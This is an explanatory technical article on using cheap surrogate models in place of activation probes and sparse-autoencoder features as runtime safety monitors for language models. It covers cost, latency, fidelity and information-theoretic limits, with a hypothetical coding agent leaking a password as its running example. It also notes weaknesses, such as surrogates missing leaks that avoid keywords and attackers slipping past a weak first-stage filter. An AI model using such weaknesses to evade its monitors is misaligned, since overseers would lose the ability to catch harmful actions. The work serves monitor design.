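# Cheap Surrogate Models of Internal Components as Runtime Safety Monitors

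## Probes, feature readouts and what can stand in for them

A runtime safety monitor is a program that checks a language model's behaviour while the model runs, so that an operator can stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Monitors commonly read text, such as the user's prompt, the model's reply and the commands it writes. Others read activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces each word. A newer idea is to train a program that needs little compute to predict what a reading of the activations would have shown, and to run that program instead.

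Suppose a coding agent repairing a failing build writes a tool call, a line of text that other software will run as a command. The call would send a settings file containing a password to an outside server. The operator wants to know whether a feature labelled "sharing credentials" was active inside the model as it wrote the line. Checking directly requires access to the model's internals and a tool that turns them into named features, and many operators have neither. Most users reach frontier models through interfaces that return text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity*. So the operator may settle for a small classifier that reads the tool call and predicts whether the feature would have been active. How much to trust that prediction depends on what the classifier copies and how the copy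 was checked.

### From tokens to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "credentials" might become "cred" and "entials". For each token the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds a function of the result:

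x_mid = x_in + attention(x_in, earlier tokens)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The model's activations are the vectors it computes along the way. In the tool call above, the activations at the token for the server's name can carry information about the settings file, which the agent named several tokens earlier.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and detects one property. The linear kind multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

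score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a toy vector h = (2, −1), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total w·h + b is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82, so a "sharing credentials" probe with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alert. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the host model (the model under watch), collected the activations of one middle layer, and adjusted the weights until the scores fitted the labels. Their simplest probe averages w·h over all the tokens of a prompt. The host computes those activations anyway, so the probe's own arithmetic is the only extra computation.

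The catch is the labels. A probe answers the one question its training data posed, and an operator with forty worries needs forty labelled datasets. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It learns a large dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, and people work out afterwards what the features mean. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the usual form, in a 2026 account that fits in three lines:

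f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The encoder turns the activation vector h into feature values f, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The decoder then reconstructs an approximation of h from f. The squared term penalises reconstruction error, and the last term adds a penalty for every active feature, so that nearly all features stay at zero. For *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on any one token. At the token that names the settings file, "sharing credentials" might be one of the 64.

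A feature's name is a guess at what its activation means. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which a program collects passages on which a feature fires, and another language model reads them and writes a short interpretation. The paper also reports that in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with public weights, about 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times over 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% never fired. Training a surrogate on a rare feature therefore requires searching for examples. The dictionaries themselves are easy to obtain, since Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total.

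A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the vector it is given. Dunefsky and colleagues keep the SAE's encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty, and change only the first term of the loss, to ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. In GPT-2, a small model, they found a feature that responds most to fragments such as "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk", and so generally fires on Polish surnames. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

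### What a surrogate reads

A probe's score and an SAE feature's value are both readouts, which measure some property of the host model's activations. A surrogate is a less compute-intensive model, or a set of rules, built to reproduce the output of a readout or an internal component. Surrogates differ most in their inputs.

A text-only surrogate reads the tool call, and perhaps the surrounding conversation, without accessing the host model. One example is seq2feature, a small classifier that predicts one SAE's features from text. Such a surrogate can also run on text from a model whose internals are closed, but because it learned from one host, its output at best estimates what that original host would have computed on the same text.

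Rules can work over text or over features. A text rule might report the feature as active whenever a call sends a file with "secret" or "env" in its name to an outside address. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a looser sort of rule: a language model receives a short description of the texts that activate a neuron, then an abstract, and predicts from those alone whether the neuron will fire, with a confidence score. A feature rule keeps the SAE and replaces only the classifier on top of it, for instance by flagging any call where "sharing credentials" and "outbound transfer" are both active. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) comes close to this. Some of its experiments convert continuous feature values to on or off, and its classifiers over SAE features reached a macro F1 (a balance of missed cases and false alarms,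 averaged over the classes) above 0.8 on safety-related tasks. The advantage of feature rules is that a person can read them, but they don't help an operator without access to the host, because the host and the SAE both still have to run.

A component surrogate takes the input of some part of the host and predicts that part's output. Transcoders are component surrogates, and so is the small network in *sparse mlp distillation*, a report on copying one MLP of a tiny story-writing model into a sparser MLP with a hidden layer four times as wide. The report argues that two networks with the same input–output behaviour are probably using the same features. This is not guaranteed, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that their own replacement may reach its outputs by different mechanisms from the original's.

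Some component surrogates come from outside interpretability research, such as *NeuroPrefetcher* (2026), which was designed to speed up inference. Its predictor reads five signals at layer 0 and predicts, for each of the next 31 layers, which cluster the activations in parts of the MLP will fall into. It has 206.8 million parameters, 2.86% of the base model's size, and runs once per generated token. Later activations can therefore be forecast coarsely from the bottom of the network, though a cluster number is much less specific than a named safety feature. A transcoder for a middle layer, by contrast, can run only after the host has run up to that layer.

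### Teachers and students

The standard way to build a surrogate is knowledge distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), where the student is a network of logical operations, traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. A classifier computes a raw score z_i for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

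q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes the teacher's small preferences among wrong answers more visible. The student trains on these flattened probabilities, called soft targets. In their example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The student can learn from this ratio, which the label "car" doesn't include.

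Training on soft targets can greatly reduce a small model's errors. On a test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one made 146 with ordinary training but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training set, and it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single learned constant. These results are a reason for operators to record the probe's actual scores, such as 0.82 or 0.55, and train the surrogate on those rather than on yes/no labels.

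The teacher of a text-only surrogate is the whole readout, meaning the host plus its probe or SAE. The readout runs once over a large collection of text, and the student learns to predict the results from the text. A text rule has the same teacher, even if a person or a language model writes it from examples without gradient training. A feature rule copies the classifier it replaces. A component surrogate's teacher is the component itself, whose recorded inputs and outputs are the training data.

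A text monitor can also be distilled into a probe. In one experiment in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a text classifier, Llama Guard, labels each completion as safe or unsafe, and a probe learns to predict the label from the host's activations. A high score for that probe means that it agrees with Llama Guard, including on completions that Llama Guard mislabels.

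### Agreement with the readout and detection of harm

Fidelity is how often a surrogate agrees with the readout it imitates. Accuracy, for a safety team, is whether a monitor's flags fall on the harmful cases. The two are easy to confuse because a faithful copy of a good detector is also a good detector. The ten invented tool calls below show how they can differ. The probe flags any call scoring above 0.5, and copies A and B are surrogates for it.

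| Tool call | Harmful? | Probe score | Probe flags | Copy A flags | Copy B flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends settings file to unknown server | yes | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| Emails a customer's password to a stranger | yes | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pastes an access token into a public bug report | yes | 0.70 | yes | no | yes |
| Uploads a backup that contains private keys | yes | 0.30 | no | no | yes |
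| Sends a dummy key to a test server | no | 0.60 | yes | yes | no |
| Replaces an old key in the company vault | no | 0.40 | no | no | no |
| Reads the settings file locally | no | 0.25 | no | no | no |
| Installs a package | no | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| Runs the test suite | no | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| Lists a folder | no | 0.05 | no | no | no |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The probe flags three out of four, so its recall is 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, here one out of six, or 17%. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.28 the probe would flag all four harmful calls, but also two of the six harmless ones. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance level. Four harmful and six harmless calls make 24 pairs,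 and the harmful call scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is about 0.92. In deployment the FPR tends to matter most, because harm is rare. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, an FPR of 1% means roughly a hundred false alarms for each harmful call.

Copy A agrees with the probe on nine calls out of ten but catches only half of the harm. Copy B agrees on eight out of ten and makes no mistakes. B is clearly the better detector, though it reproduces the probe's output less accurately. An operator who only wants to block leaks should use B, but its corrections are no use to one who wants to know what was going on inside the model. Hinton and colleagues faced a mild form of this choice and found that adding the true labels to the student's training helped. A student that cannot match its teacher exactly does better to err towards the right answer, even though this means departing from the teacher.

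If a feature is active on one call in a thousand, a surrogate that always answers "inactive" has a fidelity of 99.9%. Recomputing recall and FPR with the readout's verdicts in place of the truth is more informative. By this measure, copy A catches three of the probe's four flags and adds none. Two good models will also agree simply because both are good. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, imagine three unrelated models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. To control for this, they train another student in the same way from an independent teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher just as often, the agreement comes from general competence.

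Stanton and colleagues found fidelity surprisingly hard to achieve. On simple digits, a student could match its teacher on over 99% of test cases. On a harder image task, agreement was far lower, even when the student had the same design as the teacher. More training data raised agreement, but the student's accuracy fell. They also found low fidelity in classifying film reviews. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, report a similar result for language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smaller students, but on mathematical tasks a student's performance had no statistically significant correlation with its agreement with the teacher. None of these teachers was a safety readout, but the results make it unsafe to assume that a surrogate that detects harm well has copied its teacher well.

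Even when two models really agree, they may rely on different parts of the input. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much each answer changed. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, so models that agreed on the answer often relied on different sentences to reach it. The gap narrowed among questions with the same correct answer, which means part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. A surrogate could likewise match the "sharing credentials" feature on every call in a test set because it responds to the word "password", while the feature responds to where the file is going. The surrogate would then miss a leak that avoids the word, while the feature would still detect it.

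### The evidence so far

Research on this exact idea is new, and few studies train a low-compute surrogate for a safety readout and then check it against both the readout and the harm. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Resource accounting shows when a surrogate could save anything. Theory and toy models can establish what a surrogate could predict from its input, but not whether training will produce a surrogate that does so. Distillation and layer-replacement experiments measure fidelity, usually on ordinary text. Benchmarks that compare probes with text classifiers measure how well each detects harm, but two monitors with equal AUROC may still flag different cases. Production systems provide evidence from real traffic under real resource limits, and adversarial tests show how monitors perform when someone tries to evade them.

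Controlled tests of a monitor's access to activations come closest to the operator's problem. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) keeps the host and the monitor's design fixed and changes only the run that the monitor reads. One monitor gets the native activations, which come from the run that produced the behaviour. Others get activations from a paraphrase, a reformatted transcript or a replay under a new system prompt. All of them must predict what the host did in the original run. A text-only surrogate has less information than any of these monitors, since even the paraphrase passes through the host again.

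## What reading a model's activations costs

A surrogate loses information about the host, so it should save compute. Whether it does depends on what the operator would otherwise have to run. Once the host is running, the extra compute for a readout ranges from almost none to more than the host itself uses.

### Operations per token

Counting the multiplications and additions each monitor needs per token gives a rough comparison. Gemma 2 9B uses each of its roughly nine billion parameters about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass (one trip through all the layers) therefore takes about 18 billion operations, plus some more for attention when the context is long. The model's activation vectors have 3,584 entries. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per entry, or about 7,000 operations, and an SAE encoder needs about 7,000 for each feature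 in its dictionary.

| Computation | Operations per token | Share of the host's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7,000 | 0.00004% |
| Text surrogate with 1.5 million parameters | 3 million | 0.02% |
| SAE encoder with 16,384 features | 117 million | 0.65% |
| SAE encoder with 131,072 features | 940 million | 5.2% |
| Host forward pass | 18 billion | 100% |

If the host model is running anyway, its activations already exist. A text surrogate for a linear probe then needs about 400 times as many operations as the probe, so using it saves nothing, though neither would add noticeably to an operator's bill.

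A surrogate for a whole feature dictionary takes roughly a fortieth of the computation of the smaller encoder and a three-hundredth of that of the larger one, but an operator rarely needs the whole dictionary. In the standard encoder each feature has its own row of weights, so checking "sharing credentials" alone takes one row and about 7,000 operations, the same as a probe. An operator could check about 400 features this way before using as much computation as the text surrogate. The exception is an SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, because its encoder has to compute every feature to determine which ones to keep.

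A surrogate saves much more compute when the host would have to run only for the monitor. For example, if the coding agent is a closed model, the operator might pass its tool calls through Gemma 2 9B to read Gemma's features. This takes up to 18 billion operations per token, or about half that if the readout is at a middle layer, and the surrogate needs thousands of times fewer. The saving is just as large for old transcripts whose activations nobody saved.

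Some readouts are language models. An activation oracle takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description; a monitor would need only the first. If the describing model is as large as Gemma 2 9B and writes 60 tokens, one description takes about a trillion operations. Describing one activation vector per 40-token tool call would take more compute than generating the call, and doing so at every token would multiply total compute by about 60. A small classifier that predicts whether the description would mention leaked credentials would avoid nearly all of this computation. On compute alone, a surrogate is most worthwhile for these readouts and least worthwhile for linear probes.

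### Memory traffic

Operation counts are a poor guide to speed when a graphics processor (GPU) serves a single user, because fetching the model's weights from memory for each token takes longer than the arithmetic. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, put the work in their setting at about one operation per byte fetched, far less than the processor could handle. The delay a monitor adds then depends mostly on how many extra bytes it needs. At two bytes per weight, the larger SAE encoder above takes up 0.94 GB, the text surrogate 3 MB and the linear probe 7 kB. A busy server spreads each fetch over many users' requests, so the operation count matters more there.

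Zibakhsh and colleagues measured three monitors on the same small host model, Qwen3-0.6B, on one workstation GPU. A separate guard model of the same size, which read the text as the host generated it, added 84–89% to the time per token and used about 2 GiB of extra memory at a context of 8,000 tokens. SingProbe, a small classifier that reads activations from three of the host's layers, added 1.2–1.7% to the time per token and used about 6 MiB. Their own design, ToRA, runs the upper half of the host's layers a second time with small trained adjustments, fetching each shared weight only once for both runs. It added 2.8–4.0% with custom GPU code, but the same design slowed the host by 15–52% with standard software.

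The guard nearly doubled the delay because it was as large as the host. It would add proportionately less to a much larger host. The probe added little overhead but caught fewer unsafe responses. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 71.8%, compared with 84.7% for the guard and 83.6% for ToRA. Sharing the host's weights therefore achieved most of a guard's accuracy for a few percent of extra time. A text-only surrogate shares nothing with the host, so it must be small to keep its memory traffic low.

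### Getting activations out, and keeping them

A probe that runs on the same GPU as the host moves very little data, since only a score leaves the chip, but serving software was not designed for this. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, built because the standard package gave no access to attention patterns or activations. From version 0.18.0, vLLM can save activations itself, but Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that it saves only the prompt's activations, and that its example implementation makes the server wait while it writes them to disk. vLLM's official documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, recommends the feature for distillation, offline analysis and training the small draft models that speed up generation. An operator could therefore use it to collect training data for a surrogate, by feeding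 in finished transcripts as prompts, but not to monitor a reply as the host writes it.

Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a Python function that runs whenever a given part of the model finishes. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain that hooks are slow in production because they interrupt fast serving software, which replays a fixed sequence of GPU operations with little involvement from the main processor. Their library, DMI-Lib, copies the chosen activations into a separate buffer on the GPU and empties it in the background. This slowed offline batches by 0.4–6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average. If the model produces activations faster than the link to main memory can carry them, the operator must either stall the model or drop data. Reading at certain points inside the attention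 sublayer also changed the model's output very slightly, because the hook stopped the compiler from merging neighbouring operations.

ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares DMI-Lib with vLLM's built-in extraction feature on a 4-billion-parameter host model. vLLM's extraction reduced prompt processing speed by 20% with one request at a time and by 42% with 32. DMI reduced it by 14% and 2.7%, respectively, while collecting about 13 times as much data. ProjectDMX makes DMI-Lib, so the figures may be biased in its favor, but they show that moving activations off the GPU can add far more overhead than any probe, depending on the method used.

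Activations also take far more storage than text. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model produce 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens. One layer of Gemma 2 9B produces about 7 kB per token, while the token's text takes up around four bytes. An operator who logs 100 million tokens a day would need roughly 700 GB a day for that layer's activations and less than half a gigabyte for the text. Storing only the probe's scores takes little space, but the operator then can't run a newly trained probe on past traffic, as they could with a text surrogate, because nearly all operators keep the text. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns that activations may encode sensitive information from prompts, and recommends access controls and short retention.

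Probes also need retraining for each new host. Ant Group's security team released separate versions of SingProbe for 29 open models, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long prompts took more than ten times the computing resources of training on short ones for similar results, again because of memory bandwidth. A text-only surrogate doesn't avoid this work, because it imitates one host's readout. When the operator updates the host, someone must retrain the probe or SAE, record its outputs over a new collection of text, and train the surrogate again. This is more work than maintaining the probe alone.

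### Before, during and after the reply

How long a user waits for a monitor depends on when it runs. A text monitor can read and block a prompt without using the host, whereas a probe has to wait for the host to process the prompt, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out in arguing for a standalone classifier. Both kinds of check can still finish before the reply begins, so the difference in waiting time can be small. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small text classifier can run in parallel with the host and need not delay the first token. A plain probe on the prompt adds no appreciable delay either, but a probe that appends a question to the prompt and reads the activations at the end does, because the host has to process the extra text. When Ant Group timed SingProbe on prompts of 8,192 tokens, the first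 token arrived about 1–2% later.

A monitor that runs during generation has to keep up with the host. *AERIC* (2026) uses the term "same-pass" for a monitor that relies only on quantities the host has already computed, with no further forward pass and no repeated calls to a second model. In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) built a same-pass probe that runs inside the decoding loop, where the host produces one token at a time. The probe gives each token a safety score from the activations of a single middle layer, and each check takes less than a millisecond. The operator can combine the scores once the reply is finished, or set a threshold at which the program stops or alters the reply partway through. The accompanying recipe covers which layer to read, how to combine scores, how often to check and when to intervene.

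Shu and colleagues call their probe a "low cost surrogate", and it recovers most of the decisions of a strong guard model. The guard model reads text, but the probe reads the host model's activations, so it needs less compute because the host has already done most of the processing. A text-only surrogate for a probe can't reuse that processing and has to analyze the text from scratch.

Reported speeds are similar for other same-pass monitors. *PlugGuard*, with 20 million parameters, adds less than 0.5 ms per token, and the probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), with 12.6 million, ran in under 1 ms. *TrajGuard* (2026) takes 5.2 ms, about a quarter of the 20 ms that a host writing 50 tokens a second spends on each token. It tracks activations over a window of tokens and runs a second, semantic check when the risk stays high. In a test closer to production, with 1 to 32 requests running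 at once, SingProbe lengthened the gap between tokens by less than 0.5%.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) avoids most of the added overhead of monitoring for many risks on hosts that use speculative decoding, where a small module drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them. The module keeps a running record of the conversation in GPU memory. The method appends a few learned vectors to this record, runs the module on them and classifies the result. Each further task adds less than 1% overhead. The method also picks up details that the simplest probes miss. In a test on documents of 2,048 tokens, half of them with a passage of personal data inserted, a probe on the average of all the activation vectors was right 72% of the time. Speculative probing and a probe that scores every position separately both classified all 100 test documents correctly. The readout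 that needs the least computation may therefore be inadequate, though the two that made no mistakes also needed little.

A check during generation can also stop a reply early. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming monitor that needed only the first 18% of a response on average. For a 500-token reply generated at 50 tokens a second, it would reach a decision after about two seconds, while a monitor that waits for the full text would take ten. If the operator holds the reply back until the full-text check, the user sees nothing for those ten seconds.

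This advantage mostly disappears for tool calls, which have no effect until the agent has finished writing them and the software runs them. A text surrogate that reads a complete 40-token call performs about 120 million operations, less than 1% of the operations the host performs per token. The delay comes mainly from starting a separate program and sending it the text. Both a surrogate and a probe would be fast enough for the leaked settings file.

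A check that runs after the reply is sent adds no delay, but it can only detect harm that has already happened. The text surrogate's savings in compute and storage are clearest here, because the probe requires either stored activations or another run of the host, while the surrogate can process months of logs at a few million operations per token.

### Probes that stop early

A monitor can also spend more on hard cases than on easy ones. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with extra terms that it calculates only when it is unsure. Let z be the average of a prompt's activation vectors. After n steps the probe's total is

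s_n = b + w·z + Σ_{k=2..n} Σ_{r=1..R} λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r}·z)^k

The first part, b + w·z, is an ordinary linear probe. The terms with k = 2 depend on products of two entries of z, those with k = 3 on products of three, and so on, which lets the probe respond to combinations of activations. Oldfield and colleagues trained one degree at a time and froze the earlier ones, so the probe works as a classifier wherever it stops. It stops when its score, sigmoid(s_n), is below τ or above 1 − τ, where τ is a margin the operator chooses. Otherwise, it adds the next degree. With τ = 0.2, the probe stops after the linear part if a tool call scores 0.95, but adds the k = 2 terms if it scores 0.60.

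The tests used WildGuardMix, a large set of labelled prompts that includes many adversarial ones, and four host models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On every host, the probe evaluated to the fifth degree had a higher F1 than a linear probe, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. On Gemma 3 27B, the version that stops early often did as well as the full one while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe. In some cases, however, a higher degree did worse than a lower one.

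With R = 64, as in their experiments, and vectors of 3,584 entries, all five degrees together take about 1.8 million operations. The probe works on an average, so it performs these operations only once per prompt. A text surrogate with 1.5 million parameters needs more operations than that to read one token. Stopping early therefore saves very little computation. The stronger argument for these probes is that an operator who finds a linear probe too crude can use a better one that still takes less computation than a text surrogate, as long as the activations are accessible.

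### Two-stage monitors

Spending selectively saves much more when the expensive step is a language model. A two-stage monitor screens everything with a cheap first stage and sends selected cases to a costly second one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its average cost as

cost = c1 + f·c2

where c1 and c2 are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of harmless cases that the first stage passes on. They count only harmless cases because harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic, so f is simply the first stage's false positive rate. Take a first stage that costs 0.1% of the host's compute, passes on 5% of cases, and hands them to a second model as expensive as the host. The total is 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or 5.1%. Only the 5% have to wait for the second verdict.

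Almost all of that compute goes to the second stage. A first stage that used no compute would reduce the total to 5%, whereas one that passed on half as many cases would reduce it to 2.6%. Replacing a first-stage probe with something that uses less compute would therefore save almost nothing, and an operator would do better to make the probe more selective.

A text surrogate makes more sense as the first stage when the second stage is a readout that requires running a host model just for monitoring. Suppose the operator of the closed coding agent screens all its text with the surrogate, which takes 0.02% of the compute of a Gemma forward pass, and runs Gemma with the large SAE only on the 5% that the surrogate flags as suspicious. The average compute per token would be about 5.3% of a forward pass, compared with 105% for running Gemma and the SAE on all the text. The surrogate wouldn't have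 to reproduce the readout exactly, because the real readout would check everything it flags.

It would have to avoid missing things, however. A case that the first stage clears never reaches the second, so

overall recall = r1 × r2

where r1 is the share of harmful cases that the first stage passes on and r2 is the share of those that the second stage flags. If the first stage clears 20% of harmful cases, r1 is 0.8, and overall recall cannot exceed 80% even with a perfect second stage. With a second stage that catches 90% of what it sees, overall recall is 72%. Copy A in the earlier table of tool calls cleared two of the four harmful ones. As a first stage it would limit the whole system to 50%.

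Cunningham and colleagues found that two stages sometimes did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone. They attribute this to the two models making different mistakes, so that the first stage removed more of the second's false alarms than of its correct detections. They also warn that an attacker can bypass the stronger model by getting the weaker one to confidently classify a prompt as harmless. Lowering the first stage's threshold raises the maximum possible recall, but it also increases f, the share of traffic passed to the second stage. If f rises from 5% to 20%, the compute used in the first example rises from 5.1% to 20.1%.

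## What a substitute can know in principle

In an ordinary language model, the text and the model's weights determine the activations. A surrogate that reads the same text can therefore, in principle, infer most of what the host's activations contain without receiving them. However, it has neither the host's weights nor the computing power to use them as the host does.

### Text and weights fix the activations

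Let x be all the tokens the host has read and written so far, θ its weights and H its activations. Then

H = F(x, θ)

where F is the forward pass. A readout R turns H into a score or a flag, so for a given host its result, R(F(x, θ)), depends on x alone. The randomness in how a model picks its next token doesn't change this, since the chosen token becomes part of x.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this observation into a theorem. Mutual information, I(T; X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about T, and the data-processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase it:

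I(T; F(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

A model computes its activations from the input sentence, so they can't contain more information about any property of the sentence than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations can't contain less either, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that last condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for the standard design of language model in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activation vectors at the last token is a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors, so the function isn't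 zero everywhere, and random starting weights will almost surely give them different vectors too. Gradient descent doesn't undo this. In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector. A surrogate, however, needs only that the text determine the activations, which is true by construction.

It holds except for numerical noise. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines that attributes most of the variation to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together.

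The noise is small. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, had Llama 3.1 8B write replies token by token, then recomputed the activations from the finished text in one pass. Over 2,000 queries, they compared the 128 largest activation values at the 2,048th token of the reply. The exponent, which gives a number's rough size, matched exactly for 99.5% of the 256,000 values. Small values varied more, but the differences were still slight enough for their method to detect every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests without a false alarm. Oldfield and colleagues likewise found that monitors trained on activations rebuilt from recorded tokens performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live ones. Noise this small could flip a probe's verdict only if its score were very close to the threshold, such as 0.4999 with a threshold of 0.5.

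A second copy of the host, reading the transcript and running the same probe, is therefore a surrogate as good as the readout, but it saves no computation. The practical question is how much of the readout's result a much smaller program can recover.

### Usable information

Mutual information can't answer this, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, even if nobody can read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a family V of prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the average penalty of the best rule in the family:

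H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to the correct answer y after reading x. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that the rules may approach without reaching.) Usable information is the improvement over guessing without the input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the data-processing inequality can fail, and computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting a message.

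Suppose the coding agent works for two customers, each with a password and a server. A call is a leak if it sends one customer's password to the other's server, and the four combinations of password and server are equally common. A surrogate that only adds up a weight for each word can do no better than predict 50% for every call, because half of the calls containing any given password or server are leaks. Its log loss is 1 bit per call, the same as guessing without the text, so the usable information is 0. Now suppose one of the host's layers computes whether the password and server belong to different customers. A linear probe on that layer can predict leaks perfectly, so the usable information for linear rules rises from 0 bits to 1. A surrogate could also predict leaks from the text alone if it had a small hidden layer or looked at pairs of words.

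A larger family never leaves more uncertainty than a smaller one inside it, but the operator has to choose the best rule using a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting estimation error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the family. Pimentel and colleagues encountered this problem when predicting parts of speech in eleven languages. Probes on BERT, a model whose vectors for each word reflect the whole sentence, extracted more information than classifiers on context-free word vectors in only five of the languages. In Turkish they extracted 4.2% less, although in theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data. A readout can perform worse than a simpler text classifier for the same reason.

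How much the host's computation adds depends on the property. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring what a representation adds to a baseline, instead of scoring each separately and comparing the scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares published probes with a "floor", the score a classifier gets from simple features of the input, such as counts of short sequences of letters or words. In effect, the floor is the score of a crude text surrogate trained on the same labels as the probe.

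| Property | Accuracy from simple input features | Accuracy of published probes |
|---|---|---|
| User's age, gender, education or economic status | 92–98% | 94–98% |
| Othello board, each square as mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 99% |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 49% | 97% |

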